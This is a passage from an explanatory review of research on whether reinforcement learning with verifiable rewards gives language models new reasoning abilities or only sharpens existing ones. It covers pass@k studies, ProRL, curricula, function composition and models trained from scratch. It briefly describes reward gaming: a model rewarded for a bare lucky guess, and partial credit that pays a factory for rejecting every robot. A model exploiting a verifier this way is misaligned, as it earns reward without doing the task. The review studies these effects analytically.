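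A later experiment supports the idea that other models can respond to random rewards too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 steps, the results of the two versions differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently the instruction prompted useful behaviour that random updates could strengthen. The paper proposes random-reward training as a way to measure a model's dormant ability.

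Researchers could use the same training with random rewards as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, so most of the gain is not evidence of learning from the verifier. The verifier seems to matter much more on uncontaminated tests and in other model families. The random-reward results therefore undermine claims of new ability that rest on Qwen's MATH-500 scores, but they do not show that correct rewards only sharpen existing ability in every model.

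### Looking inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the effects of training in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared base models with trained reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, and steering vectors, which are added to activations to encourage a particular behaviour. According to the summary in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), the base models' activations already contained directions linked to reasoning, and later training taught the models when to use them.

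If steering a base model in such a direction produces the behaviour, the base model must already have much of what the behaviour requires. This is more direct evidence than a similarity between two models' answers. But later training may still teach the model to combine existing abilities in a new way, as when a model that can multiply and write Roman numerals learns to do both in one answer. Comparing a model before and after all its later training also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

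Bangera and Gupta examined 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with a billion parameters, from step 200 to step 2,600 of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues generally found a decline. Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the rise amounts to about three problems.

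They then planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue from there. For each saved version of the model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the solution contained an error. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen faulty solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

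When the error was an added 3, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, with no clear trend. Two other kinds of error gave similarly flat results. A probe for telling early versions from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer, which shows that the method could detect change there, but it did little better than guessing at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model produced its final answers but did not change its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

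The flat scores are evidence against the idea that this model improved by developing a clearer internal signal for such errors. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of learning. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it, and training could teach the model to act on a signal that was already there. The model also gained only 3.3 points on school-level problems, so there was little new ability to find.

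Bangera and Gupta go too far when they say that the rise in pass@256 proves "the knowledge was already there". If a problem becomes solvable only in a later version of the model, that would, if anything, suggest the knowledge was missing before. They also never measured the model before reinforcement learning, since their earliest version had already been through 200 steps of it.

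## What is the evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond its base model. In May 2025, researchers at NVIDIA claimed that it could, based on their results with a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Later tests found some problems that only the trained models solved, but usually found more that only the base models solved. Several papers from 2026 try to explain why both happen.

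### ProRL and unfamiliar puzzles

ProRL produced the trained model in the dice-puzzle example, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. According to Wu and colleagues, NVIDIA used GRPO with two techniques from DAPO, setting separate clipping limits and discarding questions whose rollouts all score the same. It also kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model so that the policy could keep moving away from the original model.

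ProRL's training data included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate logic, geometry, graph and game problems with checkable answers. Wu and colleagues gave ProRL and its base model thousands of attempts at such puzzles. Four of the study's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so it did not come from a rival group.

On nine types of puzzle, the base model caught up with ProRL when given enough attempts. In a hard graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other types, the base model overtook ProRL. In a leg-counting task, for example, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but within 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

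ProRL outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested on three more types of puzzle: colouring graphs with 20 vertices, transforming rows of digits, and boxnet, a task that requires answers in a strict data format. These results are the best evidence for boundary expansion in the comparison. However, the base model solved some of these puzzles, and solved more as the number of attempts rose, so allowing even more attempts might still narrow the gap.

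Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps that the base model could already do, but unreliably. Making each step more reliable can make a very rare complete solution common, as in the long calculation with six carries. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether one counts new combinations of old skills as new abilities.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that ProRL had learned to present its answers properly. The base model often wrote answers that the checker could not parse, such as a prime factorisation with exponents where the checker required repeated multiplication. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the checker more flexible before they compared the models. Without those changes, some of ProRL's lead would have come from formatting.

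### Gains and losses on standard benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also compared trained models with their base models question by question on standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. The two versions of ProRL had 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each question in the other subjects.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
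|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. On Minerva, the first version of ProRL lost 22 questions and gained none. The 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer but also gained few.

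These totals leave out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where ProRL had its clearest successes. They also count a question as solved after a single accepted answer, so some questions would switch between solved and unsolved if the models answered again. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's second version lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

ProRL's additions to GRPO were meant to keep the model's answers varied. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on the mathematics benchmarks, but the entropy of its final answers, measured over 32 attempts per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its answers agreed more often even though its individual tokens became less predictable, so high token entropy doesn't guarantee that a model is still exploring different answers.

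Yue and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation, but the two models had been trained on different questions. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had only been pretrained, on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 77 questions and lost 43 relative to the base model, while DAPO gained 37 and lost 95. However, DAPO did better on the first attempt at Minerva, with 40.8% against 36.0%. Fine-tuning had the advantage of learning from worked solutions.

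The balance of gains and losses also changes during training. Wu and colleagues trained ProRL's base model with DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Comparing the models only at the end of training can therefore miss abilities that the model gained and then lost.

### Following problems through training

In their study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues tracked 976 held-out problems over 20 epochs of training on MATH. The pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not solved 265 of them in any of 256 attempts.

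| Change from the base model | After 2 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 70 | 38 |
| Newly solved, with at least two correct answers | 27 | 17 |
| Newly solved, with at least five correct answers | 3 | 3 |

By the end, the model had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem stays the same and two batches of 256 attempts yield $c$ correct answers in total. The chance that all of them fall in the second batch is

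$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}},$$

or roughly $1/2^c$. With one correct answer the chance is 50%, and with five it is about 3%. Of the 38 problems that were newly solved at the end, 21 had only one correct answer, so few of the gains are convincing individually. The losses are better supported, because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

The model solved 134 of the 265 problems at one or more of the run's six checkpoints. That figure overstates the gain, because the model could solve a problem by luck at any of them. The 68 problems it solved at two or more checkpoints in a row are stronger evidence.

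Scoring may also account for some of the gains. Chen and colleagues' main results accept a response if any of its boxed answers is correct. Those scores imply that the base model failed about 211 of the problems, not 265. If the tracking used a stricter rule, some "new" solutions may only have been better presented.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, stopping training early. With a variant of reinforcement learning that gives less weight to correct answers, pass@256 on Minerva fell from 80.9% to 79.4% after five epochs and to 77.9% after 20. Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy came in the first five epochs.

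### How a question with no correct answers can teach

A more direct test restricted training to questions that the current policy had failed in all eight rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on questions with some correct rollouts lowered pass@256, and it fell further when more of the rollouts were correct.

Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight failures, because every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so every failure made the sampled answer less likely. If $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the question, the average update from a wrong answer is

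$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\mid\text{wrong}\right] = -\frac{\nabla(1-p)}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}.$$

Making wrong answers less likely tends to raise $p$ because it leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones that the model hasn't sampled. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 1% of the time. If training halves the probability of that wrong answer and the probabilities of all other answers grow in proportion, the correct answer's probability rises to 1.5%.

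The method doesn't remove the sampling barrier. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the size of $\nabla p$ shrinks in proportion to $p$. For a correct answer with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, the update towards it is negligible compared with the random variation from sampling different wrong answers.

But many questions that a model fails eight times are much easier than that. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The restricted training therefore probably worked in large part by discouraging common mistakes and keeping answers varied. The result shows that different updates can make more problems solvable within 256 attempts, but not that the model found methods its base model lacked.

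Chen and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It estimates how much a higher success rate on each question would improve pass@k, then weights the question accordingly. If $m$ of $n$ rollouts are correct, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the weight is

$$u(m;n,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\mid m,n\right].$$

With eight rollouts and $k$ set to 16, a question with no correct rollouts gets about 67% of the total weight, one with a single correct rollout gets 23%, and one with four or more gets none.

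| Benchmark | Pass@1, base model | Pass@1, after training | Pass@256, base model | Pass@256, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the algorithm made the model more reliable without the usual loss at 256 attempts. The only sizeable expansion was on AIME 2025, by three problems out of 30 in a single training run. Like Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the narrowing is avoidable.

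### Why gains on hard problems can disappear from the average

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that a model relies too heavily on what it learned first, which they call primacy bias. In their view, this bias makes reinforcement learning improve performance quickly on easy problems and slowly on hard ones, because the hard ones require features that pretraining did not develop well.

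They first tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In pretraining, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then used GRPO to reward correct classifications. Pass@k fell when this training began from the pretrained network but not when it began from random parameters. Practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. Random guessing soon succeeds when there are only ten possible answers, so pass@k here reflects the variety of the network's answers more than its skill.

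To see whether language models behave similarly, Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict each trained model from its starting point. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model's parameters and $\theta$ the trained model's, a linear approximation to the trained model's token scores is

$$z_{\text{lin}}(x) = z_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximation assumes that each parameter's effect on the scores stays the same throughout training. Its KL divergence from the real model was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with GRPO or DAPO, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

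These models evidently stayed close to where they started. But any small enough change to a network is nearly linear, so the contrast may partly reflect how far each training run moved the parameters. A linear change also doesn't rule out new behaviour. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in two only requires raising its score by about 14 relative to the others, which a linear change can do.

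Nguyen and colleagues then trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on easy questions, hard questions or all the questions from MATH. They left out questions that the model still could not solve after training. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
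| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard questions preserved the model's range much better than training on easy ones, although the gains over the base model are small. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. A second batch of attempts would solve some of those problems by luck, but luck would not produce a rise that continued with training. The model seems to have learned to solve some new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones.

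The base model's starting ability could explain why ProRL did well on some puzzles while other models could solve fewer mathematics problems after training. Suppose training makes 20% of unsolved problems solvable and 4% of solved ones unsolvable. If the base model solves 95 of 100 problems, the trained model gains one and loses about four. If the base model solves only 10, the trained model gains 18 and loses fewer than one.

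Wu and colleagues' counts fit this explanation only partly. The first version of ProRL solved about 4% of the questions its base model had failed, both in mathematics and in other subjects. But it failed 4% of the mathematics questions its base model had solved, and 9% of those in other subjects. Forgetting was worse outside mathematics, where one might have expected the model to have less to lose.

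### When hard questions do harm

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports results that seem to contradict the case for training on hard questions. When small pretrained Qwen models were trained with GRPO, questions of medium difficulty improved accuracy most and hard ones least. Training on easy and medium questions together worked better than training on the full dataset.

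To see why, the researchers trained models on one question at a time. Easy and medium questions usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Hard questions had erratic effects, and some left the model worse than before training. In one case, a model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no working, and the verifier rewarded it because the answer was right. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, so rewarding a lucky guess like this can teach the model to guess.

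The different findings about hard questions are compatible. This study mainly measured accuracy, while Chen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found benefits when the model had 128 or 256 attempts at a question. Chen and colleagues' restricted training also updated the model differently. It penalised wrong answers and had no rare successes to reinforce, so it could not amplify a lucky guess in the same way.

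*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also looks for changes inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder designed for sequences to measure how often and how strongly each internal feature is active during training. Training on easy questions strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those linked to deliberation. Training on medium questions strengthened features linked to both calculation and multi-step reasoning.

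This is reasonable evidence that different questions train different habits, but weak evidence that a model has acquired a new ability, even if a feature goes from almost inactive to active. The study applies the same autoencoder throughout training, so every feature it tracks belongs to one fixed set, and a feature may be inactive in the base model because nothing prompted it. The feature labels are also interpretations. To show that a feature supports a new ability, researchers would have to test whether the ability disappears when they switch the feature off in the trained model, and whether it appears when they switch the feature on in the base model.

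### Adding a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of which had already had some fine-tuning. Each model went through three rounds of the following procedure.

1. The model tries every training question up to 256 times, and the number of attempts before its first success determines the question's difficulty.
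2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 questions near or just beyond the model's limit, and the model learns from them by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of questions chosen to include both difficult ones and enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base versions had failed. The final counts imply that the trained versions failed only 38 problems that the base versions had solved.

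The teacher probably supplied part of this gain, because its solutions can show the model methods it would rarely or never have sampled. Even a few dozen solutions per round may be enough to introduce a method that GRPO then makes common. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed, or the ordering of questions without the teacher. Their results support the whole procedure, but they don't show that reinforcement learning created the new abilities.

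Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 83.3% with the same number of attempts and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Cai and colleagues don't state a length limit, but a short one would explain the difference. In that case, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers within the limit.

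Cai and colleagues' problem counts also do not match their benchmark percentages. They report that the number of problems left unsolved by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86 to 38, but their percentages for the same model imply a fall from 53 to 42, a much smaller improvement.

### Tools and many-turn tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment over many turns might take models beyond what their base models can do. For example, a model might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The environment gives the model new information between steps, which it can't get while writing a single answer. The environment can also confirm intermediate results, which makes a task easier to learn, as it does when a task is split into stages.

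None of the experiments with ProRL, overtraining, primacy bias or curricula tests this, because each model had to write a complete answer without outside feedback. A fair test would give the base model the same tools and the same number of turns, since access to a programming environment alone might let it solve more problems. The base model would also need clear instructions and a few examples of how to use the tools. Otherwise it might fail only because it did not know the required format, as with the unreadable puzzle answers.

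## What happens when the training data are fully known?

No outsider can list everything a commercial model was trained on. A solution that looks new after reinforcement learning may have been in the pretraining text, as test questions sometimes are. Researchers can get around this by inventing a task whose solutions appear in no earlier text, or by training a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves.

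Training a model from scratch gives firmer knowledge of what its data lack than inventing a task does, because other things a pretrained model has learned may help it with an invented task. Of three detailed experiments published in late 2025, two used invented tasks and one trained models from scratch.

### Composing invented functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 small functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent duplicates, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Others reverse a string, delete its vowels or interleave it with a second string. The functions have meaningless names, such as func_16, so a model cannot guess from the name what a function does.

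Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model answered 50,000 problems, each using a single function defined in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so it had to memorise what each function name meant.

Reinforcement learning with DAPO came next, with the definitions still hidden. Each problem had 16 rollouts, and the reward depended only on the final string. Some copies of the model trained on single functions and others on pairs. In one pair problem, the model has to give the output of func_2(func_16(x), 3) when x is "tiheass". The inner function returns "tiheas", so if func_2 repeats its input three times, the answer is "tiheastiheastiheas".

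The model had learned each of the 25 functions individually. During reinforcement learning, it practised combining only some of them, and the test problems used the others.

| Training after the first stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

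Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised more than two together. Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90% but taught the model almost nothing about nesting.

The last row of the table is the supervised control, in which the model again learned from its own correct answers over several rounds, using the same pair problems. The lack of any penalty for wrong answers may matter a lot. Removing adjacent duplicates does not change a string like "nar", so a model that ignores that function will sometimes be right anyway. Fine-tuning on correct answers reinforces ignoring the function, while reinforcement learning also penalises this when it produces the wrong string.

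In the control, fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers worked badly on this task. This doesn't rule out teaching composition with supervised learning, because none of the examples came from a stronger model or from a program that traced each step correctly. Fine-tuning on such worked examples might well have succeeded.

### Was the skill new to the model?

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On harder problems, the gap widened. With five nested functions, the model that had practised both single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

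A widening gap is good evidence of boundary expansion at 1,024 attempts, but the starting model might still catch up with more attempts. On a very hard problem, the gap widens over many attempts before it closes. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 100. Their success rates differ by about 1 percentage point with one attempt, 90 points with 1,024, and almost nothing with 100,000.

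The errors show more directly what changed. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify the answers to problems with three nested functions. More than half of the starting model's failures ignored the nesting, for example by working through only one function, and more than a third misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake in carrying out one of the functions.

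It is less certain that this was a new skill for Llama. Its pretraining data must have contained a lot of computer code, in which nested function calls are common. The first stage then gave it 116,000 examples that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, reinforcement learning on pairs partly undid a habit that fine-tuning had just created. Giving the original Llama model nested problems with the definitions visible would test this. If it does well, it already knew how to compose functions and only failed to do so with the memorised ones.

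The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using arithmetic on given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the string functions and on Countdown puzzles with two numbers, after which it solved about 17% of puzzles with three. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although no copy practised Countdown during reinforcement learning. With four numbers, the copy that had practised pairs solved about 6% of puzzles and the others almost none.

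A copy that was trained on pairs of string functions but not on Countdown failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a task's basic skills before it can combine them. But any Llama model of this size can add and subtract, so the failure may have been due more to the puzzle's format or to too much training on strings. In the successful case, the model may also have carried over something simpler than composition, such as a tendency to continue after the first step.

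### When practice on combinations works

Other studies also found that practising skills separately often isn't enough to solve problems that combine them. On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models nearly always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that practising only those skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

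There is more disagreement about what has to come before reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had enough of the individual skills outperformed the same model before reinforcement learning, even when both were allowed many attempts. A second model had already learned the combined task from supervised examples. Without reinforcement learning, it matched its trained version within 32 attempts, so the training had only made it more reliable.

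*Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the individual skills was not enough for reinforcement learning to improve a model. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field (a number system with a finite number of elements), where each result feeds the next calculation. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two parts. Without them it gave no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

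The two results may be compatible if the models differed in how often they succeeded at first. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of two parts, and their model probably got enough of these right to produce rewards. The other model started with chains of at least three parts. If it almost never completed one, nearly every group of rollouts would have been all wrong. Starting with two parts might have removed the need for supervised examples, although the difference in tasks could also explain the results.

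Even when composition generalises, some combinations are harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. Models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and to use tree shapes not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and still did poorly on expressions whose complicated part comes last, such as a − (b × (c − d)), possibly because a model writes from left to right and has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

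### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some of its practice problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model could not solve at all, and built a benchmark called DELTA. Its most unusual part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour. Another kind adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solution in that language could have been in the pretraining data.

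The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS. In one of them, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains blue, red, red, red (BRRR) consecutively, and reject it otherwise. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is instruction-tuned and has 4 billion parameters. The prompt explained the language and included a simple example. The model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If this covered all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate was below about one in 4,000 at 95% confidence.

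GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because no program passed every test. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit may also have rewarded poor strategies. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the right answer is to reject.

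The successful method trained the model first with partial credit, as a warm-up, and then with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues saw a similar delay with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and with other kinds of problem. One of these runs collapsed when training continued after the model had succeeded.

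The warm-up overcame the sampling barrier just as splitting a task into stages does. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.1%, a step would produce fewer than one correct program on average, but hundreds of steps would produce enough to learn from.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later get new examples right. Here the delay was in solving the training puzzles themselves, so it may have a different cause. The rise also doesn't require a sudden insight, because steady doubling looks like a long wait followed by a jump on an ordinary graph. If a success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every 50 steps, it is still under 2% after 200 steps, but it reaches 26% after 400 and is close to 100% by 500.

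### What the model learned from the puzzles

Sun and colleagues print two answers to the BRRR puzzle, one from before training and one from after. Both are programs that track how much of the pattern the robot's tape has matched so far. The table shows what each program does with the next colour.

| Matched so far | Next colour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red | Reject | Keep looking |
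| Nothing | Blue | B matched | B matched |
| B | Red | BR matched | BR matched |
| B | Blue | Reject | B matched |
| BR | Red | BRR matched | BRR matched |
| BR | Blue | Reject | B matched |
| BRR | Red | Accept | Accept |
| BRR | Blue | Reject | B matched |

The first program accepts a tape only if it begins with BRRR. The second searches past the start of the tape, and after a mismatch it treats a blue as the possible start of a new match. The second program's method is correct, and it solves other puzzles in the family once the pattern is changed.

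But the untrained model had already described its plan as a finite state machine, which is the textbook name for this kind of program. Using one to find a pattern is a standard computer science exercise, and Qwen's pretraining data very likely covered it. Sun and colleagues write that the puzzles need reasoning unlike ordinary programming, which this example doesn't support. They also rate HAS as an easy family based on the performance of four well-known models, which suggests that some of those models could solve such puzzles without special training. The training therefore seems to have taught the smaller model to apply a known method correctly in a new language. Its success rate rose from below one in 4,000 to almost 100%.

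Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only some puzzles worked. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the model on very simple Manufactoria puzzles and then gave them different intermediate ones. The first copy practised matching repeated patterns and then learned HAS almost perfectly. The second practised comparing binary numbers and made little progress on HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, so the first copy probably benefited from practising a skill that HAS needs.

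The warm-up did not work on the PREPEND family, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. Partial credit rose slightly, but no program passed all the tests. The machines can only remove colours from the front and add them to the end, so they cannot add to the front directly. One solution is to add a marker and the new colours to the end, then move the original colours from the front to the end one at a time until the marker reaches the front. A program that carries out only half of this plan does nothing useful, so partial credit may give little guidance towards the full solution.

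### Which skills carried over

DELTA also tests whether a learned skill works on different problems. In BouncingSim, a model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygonal container. Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of Qwen model on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. The untrained model could solve some of these, so the experiment used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

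| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same kind as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special paths that repeat exactly | near 0% |

The easy, medium and hard problems had smaller containers, faster balls and more collisions than the basic ones. The model had practised each complication only separately, and it solved almost no combined problems before training. Its success on them after training differs from the results in *OMEGA*, a paper by some of the same researchers. The researchers suggest that a program can combine skills by joining two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need an extra idea to connect the skills.

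The problems in the last row of the table test whether a model can find a different kind of solution. The ball's starting position and speed make it bounce back and forth along a path that repeats exactly, and someone who notices this can calculate its position directly. The trained model almost never succeeded, and Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not teach it to find new principles. That may be right, but a sufficiently accurate general simulation should also give the correct positions, so some of the failures may come from small errors that build up over many bounces.

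### Training a model from scratch

The third experiment removes the uncertainty about pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. (Zhang and Yue are not the researchers of the same names mentioned earlier.)

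A program first creates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about, say, animals in zoos or teachers in schools. A problem might give the number of elephants in one place, relate other groups of animals to it, and ask for a total. One solution begins, "Define elephants in Cedar Valley as f; so f = 2", and works through the other quantities in turn. The number of arithmetic operations measures the difficulty. Because the program has every intermediate value, it can check the full working. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so lucky guesses can't explain the results.

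Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies of the model were then trained with GRPO on 200,000 samples from different ranges of difficulty. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. It raised accuracy on the first attempt but never raised pass@128, whichever range was used for training.

The results were different for longer problems. The pretrained model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 points. The model could then solve problems longer than any in its pretraining or reinforcement learning data. Reinforcement learning on problems within the pretraining range, or on those with 17 to 20 operations, did not have this effect.

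Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves if given many attempts, and choosing new problems as the model improves. This agrees with the theory that GRPO needs occasional successes to reinforce. It also helps explain why studies on public benchmarks tend to find sharpening, since the base models in those studies already solve many of the problems within a few hundred attempts.

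### How much prior exposure a skill needs

Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of models to test whether a skill learned in one kind of story would carry over to another. In pretraining, the models saw plenty of story type A, with problems of up to 20 operations. The amount of story type B varied, and it appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal amounts of A and B at every difficulty.

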